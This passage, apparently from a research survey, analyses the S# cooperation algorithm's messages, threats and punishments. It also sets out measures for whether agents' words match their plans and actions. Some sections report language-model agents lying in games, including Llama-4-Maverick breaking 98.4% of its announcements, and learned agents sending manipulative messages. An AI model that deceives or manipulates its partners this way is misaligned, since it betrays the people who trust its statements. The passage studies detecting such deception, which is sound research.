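After forgiving the person, S# makes a very one-sided offer. Alternating between AC and BC gives S# an average of 80 points per round and the person 30. Divided by 20, these are the payoffs of (4, 1.5) that the bully in the previous section demanded. "I forgive you" means only that S# has finished punishing, so its next demand may still be unfair.

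S# did what it announced in both rounds, even though in round 38 it received 60 points for cooperating and would have received 100 by defecting once more. The person's words and actions matched less well. While S# was proposing the alternation in round 37, the person proposed "Lets always play BD", which means permanent mutual defection, and then cooperated. S# responded with praise because its praise depends on what the partner does, not on what the partner says.

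In round 35 the person wrote "You betrayed me" and "Curse you". Mathema and colleagues do not print round 34, so it is unclear whether S# had broken an agreement or had begun a punishment that the person mistook for betrayal. The person received no message from S# in round 35 or 36 to clarify this.

Mathema and colleagues also tried to infer S#'s hidden states from outside. Their program assigns a probability to every state of every expert and updates these probabilities twice each round, first after the two players' messages and then after their actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it predicted about 89% of S#'s actions and correctly identified whether S# was leading with a trigger strategy or following about 88% of the time. These figures show that S#'s behavior is regular enough for an observer to track. They are weaker evidence of what a person could learn from the messages, because the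 program contained a model of S#'s speech machines and also saw its past actions.

### Plans that are too long to spell out

In a game with one move per round, S# can describe a plan exactly by naming a joint action or a pair of them. In a game with many moves per round, a plan may specify a long series of actions, which people would not normally list. S# uses the same speech machines in these games but describes its plans by their results. It calls a plan that gives both players similar payoffs "cooperative" or "fair". For an unequal plan, it states which player gets the higher payoff.

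These descriptions work in any game, but several plans can fit the same description. One example is the Block Game, a test game in *Cooperating with machines*. Two players take turns choosing from nine blocks until each has three, and score points if their blocks form a valid set. They can score 18 points each in every round, or take turns getting the best set, which gives 40 points to one player and 10 to the other, an average of 25 each. Both plans are fair, but the second gives each player an average of 7 more points per round. In the running example, "fair" would fit both mutual cooperation, with 3 points each, and taking turns to defect, with an average of 2.5.

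The partner has to work out which plan S#'s message refers to, and a mistake could matter because S# still compares the partner's actions with its exact plan. Suppose the plan is to take turns in the Block Game and it is the partner's turn to receive 10. If the partner thinks "fair" means 18 each and plays for that, the partner would get 8 points more than planned and S# would get 22 fewer. S# could treat this honest misunderstanding as a profitable deviation. Even so, Crandall and colleagues report that such phrases can be enough to show people what S# expects of them.

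### How S# uses its partner's proposals

When the partner proposes a plan, S# first considers only the experts that fit it and whose potential, *ρ*, meets the aspiration level, *α*:

*E*(*t*) = { *e* in *E*cong(*t*) : *ρₑ*(*t*) ≥ *α*(*t*) }

*E*cong(*t*) is the set of experts whose plans are congruent with the partner's latest proposal. In a game with one move per round, S# checks this by comparing the joint actions in the proposal with those in the expert's offer. In more complex games, it must again use general descriptions. If the partner proposes to be "fair" or to "cooperate", S# can look for experts whose payoffs are similar to those of the Nash bargaining solution.

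Suppose a partner in the running example proposes permanent mutual cooperation while S#'s aspiration level is 3.93. The experts that fit this proposal can yield at most 3 points per round, so none qualifies and S# selects an expert as S++ would. If the aspiration level has fallen to 2.9, the trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation qualifies. The one that demands (4, 1.5) also meets this level, and without a proposal S# might choose it and spend many rounds pressing for an unfair deal. With the proposal, S# excludes that strategy immediately because it doesn't fit.

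A proposal helps S# choose among the outcomes it already finds acceptable, but it does not lower S#'s aspiration level, which changes only with the payoffs S# receives. A person who offers a fair deal early in the game may therefore have to keep offering it until low payoffs have reduced that level enough for S# to accept.

Listening also exposes S# to deception. A partner could propose mutual cooperation in every round and defect each time. Once S#'s aspiration level was 3 or lower, it would keep accepting, and the partner could exploit it for a while. To limit this, S# listens less often the more its partner fails to do what it proposed.

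Oudah and colleagues give an exact rule for a related algorithm, EEE#, which has the same experts as S# but usually follows the one with the highest estimated payoff. When an expert fits the partner's proposal, EEE# estimates its value as

*w* × (value of the proposal) + (1 − *w*) × (estimate from experience)

with *w* = 1/(1 + *k*/9), where *k* is the number of rounds in which EEE# has already followed that expert. At first *w* is 1, so EEE# takes the proposal at face value. After nine rounds *w* is 1/2. If a partner has promised 3 points per round and EEE#'s experience suggests 0.5, the estimate is then 1.75. A broken promise loses its influence as the evidence against it builds up, and EEE# needs no separate record of who has lied.

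### Why S# stops talking

S# also speaks less to a partner who repeatedly ignores its proposals. *Cooperating with machines* gives two reasons. An agent that honestly reveals its plans is easier to exploit, and people use silence to punish others and show displeasure.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a partner who believes S# will cooperate can gain by defecting, and S# may be following an expert that never punishes.

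For EEE#, which generates its messages in the same way as S#, Oudah and colleagues give the probability of speaking as

*P* = 1 − 0.1*b*, for *b* from 0 to 9

where *b* is the number of times the partner has not followed a proposal. The algorithm always speaks to a partner who has followed every proposal. After four failures it speaks 60% of the time, and after nine only 10%.

The rule applies the same way whether the partner understood the proposal and rejected it, misread it, or was testing an alternative. As a result, S# explains less to a confused partner, who needs more explanation. As S# speaks less, its partner is in much the same position as the people who played the silent S++. S#'s silence in rounds 35 and 36 of the transcript may be an example, although some entries in its lists of sentences also call for silence.

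### Where words and actions can still diverge

*Cooperating with machines* states that S# "typically carries out the plans it proposes", because the proposals come from its intended behavior. It does not always do so, because it can stop following an expert after sending messages based on that expert's strategy.

A message from S# can accurately describe the current expert's plan and still be a poor prediction of what S# will do. "Let's always play" is the clearest case, because the expert's plan has no end date but S# commits to the expert for only *m* rounds before it reconsiders. S# could also announce a punishment, begin it, and then switch to an expert with a different plan because its recent payoffs were disappointing.

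S# can warn its partner of such a change by saying that it is going to explore other options. But in the lists that Oudah and colleagues publish, the fourth entry for this event is silence, and S# gives no warning the fourth time or any time after that. The partner may then hear a new proposal without hearing that S# has dropped the old one.

An explanation can mislead even when the plan behind it is clear. S# rejects a proposal either because it distrusts the partner or because the proposal seems unfair. Early in a game, its aspiration level may be too high for it to accept mutual cooperation. If it has no reason to distrust the partner, the only explanation left is that the proposal is unfair, even though mutual cooperation gives both players the same payoff. "Unfair" would then mean that the payoff was below S#'s aspiration level.

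Whether S# does what it announces also depends on the order of events within a round. In *Cooperating with machines*, S# selects an expert using the partner's last proposal, sends that expert's messages and then acts. Mathema and colleagues model each round with two states, one for sending messages and one for acting. Between the two, S# processes the proposals the players have just exchanged and can select its expert again. If the partner's proposal is acceptable to S#, S# may follow it instead of making the move it just announced. The announcement would have matched S#'s plan when S# sent it, but not the action that followed.

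## How the match between words and actions is measured

An agent's announcement can match its plan but not its later action, so whether it was honest depends on which one an observer compares it with. A message can also be informative without being true, or true without affecting anyone. Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether a message matches the agent's plan, whether it matches the action, whether it is informative, and whether it affects anyone.

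| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the announcement match the agent's plan at the time? | Rate of insincere announcements |
| Does the action match the announcement? | Rate of broken promises |
| Does the message carry information about the action? | Mutual information |
| Does the message change what the partner does? | Causal influence |

### Insincere announcements and broken promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, separate plans, announcements and actions in games between large language models, which are programs that generate text. In each round, an agent writes a private plan, announces an action to the others and then acts. This gives two rates:

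insincere announcements = (announcements that differ from the planned action) / (all announcements)

broken promises = (announcements that differ from the final action) / (all announcements)

Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma announces that it will cooperate. Its plan and its action can then combine in four ways.

| Plan | Action | Insincere announcement? | Broken promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
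| Cooperate | Cooperate | No | No |
| Cooperate | Defect | No | Yes |
| Defect | Cooperate | Yes | No |
| Defect | Defect | Yes | Yes |

S# can break a sincere promise if it switches experts between speaking and acting. An agent can also keep an insincere promise, for example if it planned a betrayal but changed its mind after reading its partner's message. Shi and colleagues calculate a premeditation rate, the share of broken promises that the agent already planned to break when it made them.

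To measure insincerity, an observer needs access to the agent's plan. S#'s plan is part of the program's state, so a researcher can look it up. A language model's plan is text the model wrote, and Shi and colleagues warn that it may not reflect the computation that produces the action. In an earlier experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, 2026) assigned the models their announcements, so the experiment could measure broken promises but not insincere announcements.

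The rates also depend on which announcements the researcher counts. An agent might announce defection 60 times and always defect, and promise cooperation 40 times but cooperate only 20 times. It would break 20% of its announcements but 50% of its promises to cooperate. The 50% rate matters more to a partner deciding whether to trust such a promise.

### How much a message tells about the action

Mutual information measures how much a message reduces an observer's uncertainty about the action:

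*I*(*M*; *A*) = Σ *P*(*m*, *a*) log₂ [ *P*(*m*, *a*) / (*P*(*m*) *P*(*a*)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of a message *m* and an action *a*. *P*(*m*, *a*) is the share of rounds in which the two occur together, while *P*(*m*) and *P*(*a*) are the shares in which each occurs, with or without the other. If the message and the action are unrelated, *P*(*m*, *a*) equals *P*(*m*) × *P*(*a*), so every logarithm is 0. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

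Four imaginary agents show how this measure differs from the rate of broken promises. Each says either "I will cooperate" or "I will defect" before every round. The truthful agent always does what it says and the reverser always does the opposite, and each cooperates in half of the rounds. The unreliable promiser and the reliable promiser both promise to cooperate every time, but the unreliable one does so in only half of the rounds, while the reliable one does so in all of them.

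| Agent | Says "cooperate" | Cooperates | Broken promises | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful agent | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Reverser | 50% | 50% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Unreliable promiser | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Reliable promiser | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |

The truthful agent either promises to cooperate and does so, or announces that it will defect and does so. Each combination has probability 1/2 and contributes 1/2 × log₂[(1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2)] = 1/2 bit, for a total of 1 bit. The reverser has the same probabilities with the actions swapped, so it also scores 1 bit. A partner who knows that it always does the opposite of what it says can predict each action from its message.

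The unreliable promiser sends the same message before both actions, so the message doesn't help anyone predict which action it will take. Both terms of the formula are 1/2 × log₂[(1/2) / (1 × 1/2)] = 0. The reliable promiser also scores 0, because log₂[1 / (1 × 1)] = 0. Its message is always true, but an observer who knows its record can already predict its action. A consistent liar therefore gets the highest possible mutual information score and a perfectly reliable cooperator gets the lowest, so mutual information can't measure honesty on its own.

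If an agent announces both actions equally often and breaks each kind of announcement at the same rate *q*, the formula becomes

*I* = 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

Rates of 10% and 90% both give 0.53 bits. At 50%, the messages carry no information.

An agent can also break every promise and score 0 bits. Llama-4-Maverick, one of the models that Shi and colleagues tested, came close to this in a game where diners split the bill equally. It announced that it would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, breaking its word 98.4% of the time. Since its order hardly ever varied, an observer could learn almost nothing more about it from the announcements.

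*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) treats a value near zero as a sign that a language model is lying. This inference is unsafe because the reliable promiser also has a value near zero, and it does not lie. The paper also counts broken promises directly, and that count is better evidence for its description of one agent as deceptive.

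The result also depends on what the observer already knows. Someone meeting the reliable promiser for the first time does not know that it always cooperates, so its promise may be useful to them. But a truthful agent that copies its partner's last move can send varied, accurate messages that tell the partner nothing new. To measure what a message adds to the history *H*, researchers can use conditional mutual information, *I*(*M*; *A* | *H*), which applies the same formula within each possible history and averages the results.

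*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) uses the term speaker consistency for the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. In that paper, an agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. The reverser meets this definition, which does not require messages to be true. The name "speaker consistency" now covers several formulas. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) scales its version to run from 0 to 1, and *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the name for the similarity of messages about the same type of event, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

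### Whether the partner listens

Lowe and colleagues' term for the other side of communication is positive listening, which means that some message changes how the listener behaves. To measure it, a researcher holds the listener's situation fixed, changes the message and sees how the listener's choice changes. Jaques and colleagues calculate the causal influence of a message *m* as

influence(*m*) = Σ *P*(*b* | *m*, *s*) log₂ [ *P*(*b* | *m*, *s*) / *P*(*b* | *s*) ]

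Here *b* is the listener's action and *s* is everything else the listener knows. *P*(*b* | *s*) is the probability of that action averaged over all the messages the speaker might have sent. The influence is 0 if the listener would have acted the same way whatever the message.

Suppose a listener cooperates with probability 0.9 after "I will cooperate" and 0.3 after "I will defect", and the speaker sends each message half the time. The average probability of cooperation is 0.6. The influence of "I will cooperate" is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), or about 0.33 bits. The influence of "I will defect" is about 0.27 bits, which makes the average 0.30. The calculation doesn't use the speaker's own action, so a liar the listener believes has as much influence as an honest speaker.

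Observing which messages and responses occur together can mislead in two ways. After a round of mutual cooperation, one player may promise to cooperate again, and the other may cooperate because the last round went well, without having read the message. Observation can also fail to show that a listener is using the messages. Lowe and colleagues give the example of a speaker that always announces its action truthfully in games whose payoffs change at random. The listener uses each message to find its best reply, but the same message calls for different replies in different games, so messages and replies look unrelated when averaged over many games.

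Researchers can rerun a program in the same situation with a different message, but they cannot do this with a person, who would remember the first attempt. With people, they can instead compare games with and without messages, which shows the effect of being able to talk but not of any particular message.

### Agents that learn their own signals

These measures became important in research on agents that start without a language. Researchers train neural networks by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they have led to rewards, and let the networks exchange arbitrary symbols. At first a symbol has no meaning, so nobody can say whether an agent that sends "3" has broken a promise. Mutual information works here because it does not depend on what the symbols mean. In this setting, the reverser would not be lying, since "cooperate" would be its word for "defect". People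 and language models, by contrast, use English sentences whose ordinary meaning their partners already know.

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested whether conflicting interests prevent such signals from developing. Two agents divided a random pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each had its own hidden values for them. They alternated for four to ten turns, and either could accept the other's latest proposed division. If they didn't agree in time, both got nothing. In some versions they saw each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. In others they could exchange strings of symbols as cheap talk.

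Cao and colleagues trained each selfish agent on its own reward and each prosocial agent on the sum of both agents' rewards. They measured success as the share of the highest possible joint reward that the agents earned.

| What the agents could exchange | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cheap talk only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Cheap talk and binding proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

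Cheap talk did not help the selfish agents. They mostly repeated a single symbol and randomly alternated in taking all the items, which resembles a babbling equilibrium. Binding proposals helped them learn to compromise. Cheap talk brought the prosocial agents' joint reward close to the maximum, although they were already doing well without it.

Cao and colleagues also trained a program to predict the agents' hidden values from their messages. Guessing at random would be right about 20% of the time. With selfish pairs, the program was right 21% of the time for the agent that moved first and 25% for the other. With prosocial pairs, it was right 26% and 81% of the time. The second agent had learned to reveal its values and the first to listen, although the rules of the game did not assign these roles.

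The selfish agents had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a misleading message. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated play would make cheap talk easier to verify, but they did not test this. The failure may not apply to every learning agent whose interests differ from its partner's. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that a sender that learns by reinforcement can raise payoffs above those in the best equilibrium of the standard cheap-talk model, even when the two sides' preferences differ.

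#### Signals that nobody uses

Lowe and colleagues found that learned messages can carry information without influencing the agent that receives them. They trained pairs of agents on games whose payoffs changed at random every round, and each agent's messages began to predict its own actions. But when the researchers changed a message, the other agent's choice stayed practically the same in 89% of games with two actions per player, 98% with four and 99.9% with eight.

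They then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. This made communication impossible, but speaker consistency hardly changed.

| Training with two actions per player | Speaker consistency |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 |
| A random message replaces each message before delivery | 0.198 |
| The part of the network that chooses messages receives no training | 0.171 |
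| Separate networks choose messages and actions | 0.028 |

The last two rows show why. A single network chose both the message and the action. As it learned to act, its internal layers came to group situations by the best action, so even an untrained message output reflected some of that grouping. The messages were of little use to the listeners, which could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

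S#'s messages and actions also both come from its current expert, so the messages would carry information about its actions even if every partner ignored them. To show that the messages have an effect, a study must compare partners who receive them with partners who don't.

When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, Lowe and colleagues' agents did not learn to communicate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, they earned an average of 1.001 and had a speaker consistency of 0. Each could simply learn that the other always defected.

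#### Rewarding influence

Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents during training for sending messages that changed what others did in two games about sharing a limited supply of apples. These agents learned faster and earned more as a group for most of the training than agents that received only the game's reward. The more messages influenced an agent, the more it tended to earn (correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other), which suggests that the messages were useful to the agents that followed them.

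Jaques and colleagues argue that listeners would learn to ignore a speaker who misled them, because only the reward from the game shaped the listeners' actions. They add that this may not hold if agents meet only once. The argument also requires listeners that can keep learning. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first trained a cooperative team, then froze its behavior and trained a self-interested agent that shared the team's communication channel. The self-interested agent learned to send manipulative messages, and the frozen team could not learn to disregard them.

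Training agents to signal and listen does not guarantee useful communication. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) rewards speakers for sending different messages in different situations and listeners for reacting differently to different messages. It notes that most behavior that maximizes these rewards earns little in the game itself, because speakers can report irrelevant facts and listeners can react in harmful ways.

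Recent work still uses the distinction between signaling and listening. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey that links game theory with reinforcement learning, pairs positive signaling with mutual information and positive listening with causal effect. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) adds a test of whether agents interpret a signal in the same way, and also records whether they coordinate successfully. The agents learn the signals while acting in separate environments.

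### How S# and people score

In the last of the S# user studies, pairs of S# cooperated more than pairs of people did. *Cooperating with machines* attributes the difference to how people behaved. A sizable share of participants broke some of their verbal commitments, and many stopped cooperating after mutual cooperation was established. Those who stopped nearly always lost points as a result. S# typically did what it proposed and kept cooperating once mutual cooperation was established, which Crandall and colleagues call honesty and loyalty.

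They then estimated how often pairs of people would have cooperated if everyone had been honest and loyal in this sense but had otherwise behaved the same. On average, the pairs would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# agents.

The estimate is calculated from recorded games and relies on the strong assumption that all other behavior stays the same. Someone who promises to cooperate and then defects could become honest by cooperating, as the estimate requires, or by announcing the defection, which would add no cooperation. But partners who saw more kept promises might have trusted more and cooperated more, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It also combines broken promises with abandoned cooperation, which can happen without any promise.

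Mathema and colleagues tested more directly whether messages carry information about actions. They used their model of S#'s internal states to predict the players' moves in 24 Prisoner's Dilemma games of 51 rounds each, first with the messages and then without them. Half the games were between two people and half between a person and S#, for a total of 36 human players and 12 S# players.

| Players | Correct predictions with messages | Correct predictions without messages |
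|---|---|---|
| S# | 89.05% | 85.62% |
| All people | 88.45% | 88.02% |
| People other than the frequent liars | 93.31% | 92.2% |
| Frequent liars | 68.35% | 70.59% |

Messages improved predictions most for S#, whose words and actions the program was built to model. The gain was 3.4 percentage points, or fewer than two extra correct predictions in a 51-round game. For people as a whole, the gain was close to zero, and for the frequent liars, the messages made predictions slightly worse.

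The frequent liars proposed one action and took another about 51% of the time, compared with 18.6% for the other people. When there are only two possible actions, announcements tend to carry the least information if they are false about half the time. If these players had consistently done the opposite of what they announced, a program that learned this habit could have predicted their actions very well.

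Half of the 48 players repeated the same action in more than 75% of the rounds, so messages could add little to predictions based on past behavior. A person who nearly always cooperates, for example, can send accurate messages that barely improve such a prediction. The small gains therefore do not show that people's messages were mostly false.

The results for the liars need particular caution. Mathema and colleagues found this group by looking at players the program predicted correctly less than 80% of the time, and the reported averages imply there were only seven of them. Choosing players because predictions had gone badly could by itself make the messages look unhelpful. The paper's significance tests compare two methods of prediction, so they do not show that the messages made a difference for any group.

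The study's definition of lying is also broad, because it covers any case in which a player proposes one action and takes another. In round 37 of the transcript in the previous section, the person proposed permanent mutual defection and then cooperated, as S# had asked. This counts as a lie, although the person may have just given up a proposal that S# had not accepted.

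## What S#'s messages did to cooperation with people

An honest message helps an agent only if it changes what the partner does. *Cooperating with machines* reports three user studies in which 220 participants played 472 games. One was the study in which S++ played without messages, and the other two let the algorithm send them.

### Games with and without messages

In the final study, 66 volunteers played repeated games with one another and with S#, without knowing who their partner was. In some games both players could send messages at the start of each round, and in the others neither could. According to the preprint of *Cooperating with machines*, people chose from the same fixed list of sentences as S#, so S# had no larger vocabulary than they did and its phrasing could not reveal that it was a machine.

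The three games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game. Oudah and colleagues also used them and printed the payoffs, which show what cooperation requires in each game.

| Game | Cooperative outcome | Average payoff to each player | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate | 60 | Defecting alone pays 100 and leaves the partner with 0 |
| Chicken | Both back down | 84 | Standing firm alone pays 100 and leaves the partner with 33, but both get 0 if both stand firm |
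| Alternator Game | The players take turns getting the larger payoff | 70 | Getting the larger payoff every time pays 100 and leaves the partner with 40 |

Without messages, people seldom established cooperation, either with one another or with S#. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which each kind of pair cooperated. Pairs of S# cooperated more often still, and even without messages they cooperated as often as people who had them. Two copies of the same algorithm compute the same compromises and drop their demands in the same way, which may be why they depended less on messages than people did.

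Cooperation also paid. Across the study, the share of cooperative rounds and the payoff a player received had a correlation of 0.909.

Messages helped mainly by letting pairs reach an agreement sooner. Crandall and colleagues counted how many rounds each pair needed before it cooperated twice in a row, and pairs that included a person needed fewer rounds when they could talk. This fits the earlier hypothesis that S++ struggled with people because it could not talk.

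The analysis of how quickly pairs came to cooperate used only 36 pairings of each type that involved people, spread over three games. The doubling is therefore better evidence that messages helped than of how much they would help in any one game.

The comparison also changed several things at once. Allowing messages let S# both send and receive them, and let the person do the same. Any of these changes could have raised cooperation.

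### An algorithm that spoke but did not listen

An early version of S#, called S#-, sent messages to its partner but ignored the ones it received. Crandall and colleagues tested it in the Block Game, in which two players share a set of nine blocks.

S#- earned substantially more from its human partners when it could talk, and so did people who played one another. Sending messages can therefore help an algorithm that ignores the replies. Messages also helped in a game where S# has to describe its plans in general terms such as "fair", and where the silent S++ had usually failed to establish cooperation with people.

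Crandall and colleagues still regard the inability to listen as a handicap. When they simulated games between copies of the algorithm, speaking and listening each made cooperation easier. But the copies make proposals that fit each other's plans exactly, and people often don't, so the simulations are a poor guide to how much listening helps with a human partner.

### More threats and less praise

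The researchers sorted the 19 speech acts of the final study into five categories and counted how often S# and people used each category. S# sent significantly more threats and more messages classed as hate, while people sent more praise.

The rules that govern S#'s speech explain at least part of this. S# backs a new plan with a threat and comments on the punishments it carries out, with messages such as "In your face!" A person with the same list of sentences can propose a plan without a threat and punish without comment.

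Participants took S# for a human about as often as they took other people for humans, and their ratings of the two as partners did not differ significantly. S# and the people used the same sentences, so participants could not identify S# by its insults.

The final study used only one style of speech, so it could not show whether S# would have done better with kinder words or whether the threats helped it succeed. Oudah and colleagues varied the style.

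### Friendly, plain, rude and silent partners

The first study combined two algorithms, S# and the more lenient EEE#, with four personas. Three personas used the friendly, plain and hostile wordings described earlier, and the fourth sent no messages.

| Persona | Named after | How it speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie | Dale Carnegie, author of *How to Win Friends and Influence People* | Praises the partner, avoids criticism and appeals to the partner's interests |
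| Spock | The *Star Trek* character | States plans and facts without emotion |
| Biff | The bully in *Back to the Future* | Insults the partner and takes credit for good results |
| Thumper | The rabbit in *Bambi*, who is told to say nothing if he can't say something nice | Says nothing, but still takes the partner's proposals into account |

Ninety-six volunteers at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi took part. Half played with S# and half with EEE#. Each person played four games of 50 rounds, with a different persona in each, and did not know whether the partner was a person or a program. Three of the games are in the payoff table above. In the fourth, called Endless, one of the players would gain by switching actions, whichever pair of actions they choose.

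Everyone played the games in the same order, but the researchers rotated the personas through all 24 orders so that no persona had an easier set of games. A computerized voice read the partner's messages over headphones. Participants had five ready-made sentences for proposing plans and for accepting or rejecting them, and could write up to 30 messages of their own in each game.

Oudah and colleagues judged each combination by its influence on people and by how much people liked it. They measured influence in two ways:

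- the algorithm's average payoff;
- the share of rounds in which the participant "cooperated", meaning that the participant chose the action that was best for the algorithm, given what the algorithm did.

This second measure is looser than mutual cooperation, which Crandall and colleagues counted. It includes cases where a person cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma while the algorithm defects, so an algorithm that successfully bullied people would score well.

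There were also two measures of liking. One combined whether participants wanted to play with the partner again and whether they picked it as their favorite of the four. The other averaged their ratings of the partner on eight character traits, including trustworthiness and vengefulness.

Across both algorithms, the silent persona, Thumper, did worse than each of the three speaking personas on both measures of influence (*p* < 0.001). Even Biff, which called its partners "egghead" and "pus-brain", did better than Thumper, probably because its messages also contained useful information. Biff proposed plans in exactly the same words as Carnegie, and a person could learn from "u will regret having backstabbed me" both that the last move was unwelcome and that a punishment was coming.

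Rudeness did more damage to the algorithms' reputations. When EEE# spoke as the rude Biff, people rated its character lower than when it stayed silent, and they thought it especially unintelligent. S# scored poorly on both measures of liking whether it spoke as Biff or stayed silent as Thumper, so silence did not protect its reputation. A person whom S# punishes without explanation sees only a partner that keeps defecting, which may look as hostile as an insult.

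Politeness added surprisingly little. Carnegie, which thanked its partners, sympathized with them and apologized for punishing them, did about as well on all four measures as Spock, which only reported what it was doing. Oudah and colleagues conclude that not offending people may matter more than flattering them. Their second study, which took away the algorithm's ability to explain its plans and understand proposals, suggests that this ability accounted for much of Carnegie's success.

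Each algorithm played only 12 games with each persona in each game type, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for friendliness. Participants also played for money and met each partner for only 50 rounds. Friendliness might matter more in longer relationships, or where people can choose their partners.

### Words backed by punishment

S# and EEE# used the same sentences but behaved differently when a person took advantage of them. After being exploited, S# defected immediately 76% of the time, and EEE# only 27% of the time. A person could therefore usually ignore EEE#'s threats without immediate punishment.

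The running example shows how much this matters. Suppose a person has just defected against a cooperating partner and considers defecting again. If the partner retaliates with probability *r*, the second defection earns an average of

1 × *r* + 5 × (1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.76, continued exploitation earns the person 1.96 points, well below the 3 points for mutual cooperation. With *r* = 0.27, it earns 3.92 points, more than cooperating. The two rates are averages over four games and may have been different in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, but the gap between them is large enough to reverse the person's incentive.

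S# earned more than EEE# when it spoke as Carnegie (*p* < 0.001), Biff (*p* = 0.001) or Spock (*p* = 0.015). People paired with S# earned less than people paired with EEE# (*p* < 0.001), because they could not exploit S# as easily.

Oudah and colleagues report an advantage for S# with its three speaking personas but not with its silent one. This suggests that messages and punishment worked best together. People have trouble interpreting a punishment that comes without a message, and they can discover that a threat is empty by testing it.

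Carnegie's mild threats worked about as well as Spock's blunt ones, presumably because S#'s actions showed partners what would happen if they defected, whatever the wording.

People also did not clearly prefer the partner that let them earn more. EEE# had slightly better character ratings overall, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.052), and people were not significantly more eager to play with it again (*p* = 0.232). With the friendly or plain wording, they liked S# about as much as EEE#.

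However, EEE# differs from S# in more than punishment. It more readily accepts deals that give its partner much more than EEE# gets, and it uses a different rule to evaluate proposals. Its lower earnings could come partly from accepting bad deals. A cleaner test would compare S# with a version of itself that makes the same threats but never carries them out.

### A robot that always listened

Thumper received its partner's messages but sent none, so its poor results suggest that sending messages matters even when the algorithm can already receive them. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*. They used S# to control a robot named Tibor, which sat across a table from people and played the Block Dilemma, a version of the Block Game played for real money.

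All 45 participants could speak to the robot using a set of approved phrases, and S# took their proposals into account in every condition. The conditions differed only in what the robot expressed. It could announce its plans and expectations, show a "personal touch" through facial expressions and remarks about its feelings, do both, or do neither. The experiments with people therefore differ in how well they separate the effects of S#'s speaking from those of its listening.

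| Experiment | Did the algorithm speak? | Did it listen? |
|---|---|---|
| Final study in *Cooperating with machines* | Only in games with messages | Only in games with messages |
| S#- in the Block Game | Only in games with messages | Never |
| Oudah and colleagues, first study | With three of the four personas | Always |
| Whiting and colleagues, robot study | Varied by condition | Always |

When the robot gave no signals, it and its partner cooperated in about 25% of rounds. In each of the other three conditions, the rate was more than twice as high. Announcing plans raised cooperation significantly (*p* = 0.009). It also raised people's earnings from $0.46 to $0.76 per round and the robot's from $0.76 to $1.04.

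Listening to people's proposals was not enough to secure cooperation. The best fair arrangement was to take turns collecting the valuable square blocks. Eight people suggested this to the robot that gave no signals, but only three of these pairs ever managed it. When the robot gave signals of either kind, 23 of the 28 pairs in which the person suggested taking turns managed it. In one of the failures, the robot was ready to let the person have all the squares, but the person had no way of knowing this and went for a different set. In another, the robot ignored the proposal and tried to bully its partner. Two other people proposed taking turns and then refused to give the robot its turn.

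The personal touch also raised cooperation when the robot said nothing about its plans (*p* = 0.007). This complicates the explanation that S#'s messages work by conveying its strategy. A pleased or angry face may tell people something about the robot's goals, but people may also be more willing to cooperate with a machine that seems aware of them. The study had only about 11 people in each condition, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

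#### Why silence was such a problem for S#

In another of Whiting and colleagues' studies, ten pairs of people played without communicating. They never took turns with the squares, but they mostly settled on a safer arrangement that gave both players a fair but smaller payoff every round. Silent pairs of S# often found the more profitable arrangement of taking turns. When a silent S# played with a person, the two frequently fought over the blocks, and both lost money.

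This was probably not because people disliked playing with a robot. In a further test, ten participants faced a human who secretly made the moves that S# chose. They fought significantly more than silent pairs of people did (*p* = 0.014), and their results looked much like those with the silent robot. Whiting and colleagues attribute most of the problem to S#'s high initial aspiration level, which rules out the safe arrangement at first, when people are most likely to try it.

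Some of the benefit of S#'s messages may therefore come from solving a problem that its own strategy creates. An algorithm that started with the safe compromise might need fewer messages. But in the games in *Cooperating with machines*, pairs of people also cooperated poorly without messages, so S#'s strategy cannot be the only reason messages helped there.

The robot study supports the earlier finding that S#'s speech promotes cooperation, but it is not an independent replication, because Crandall is an author of all three papers. All of the experiments involved volunteers and two-player games in which both sides knew the payoffs. *Cooperating with machines* covers only five games with people. Oudah and colleagues let participants write freely, but participants had to use ready-made sentences to propose actions, so the studies do not show how well S# would handle plans people put in their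 own words.

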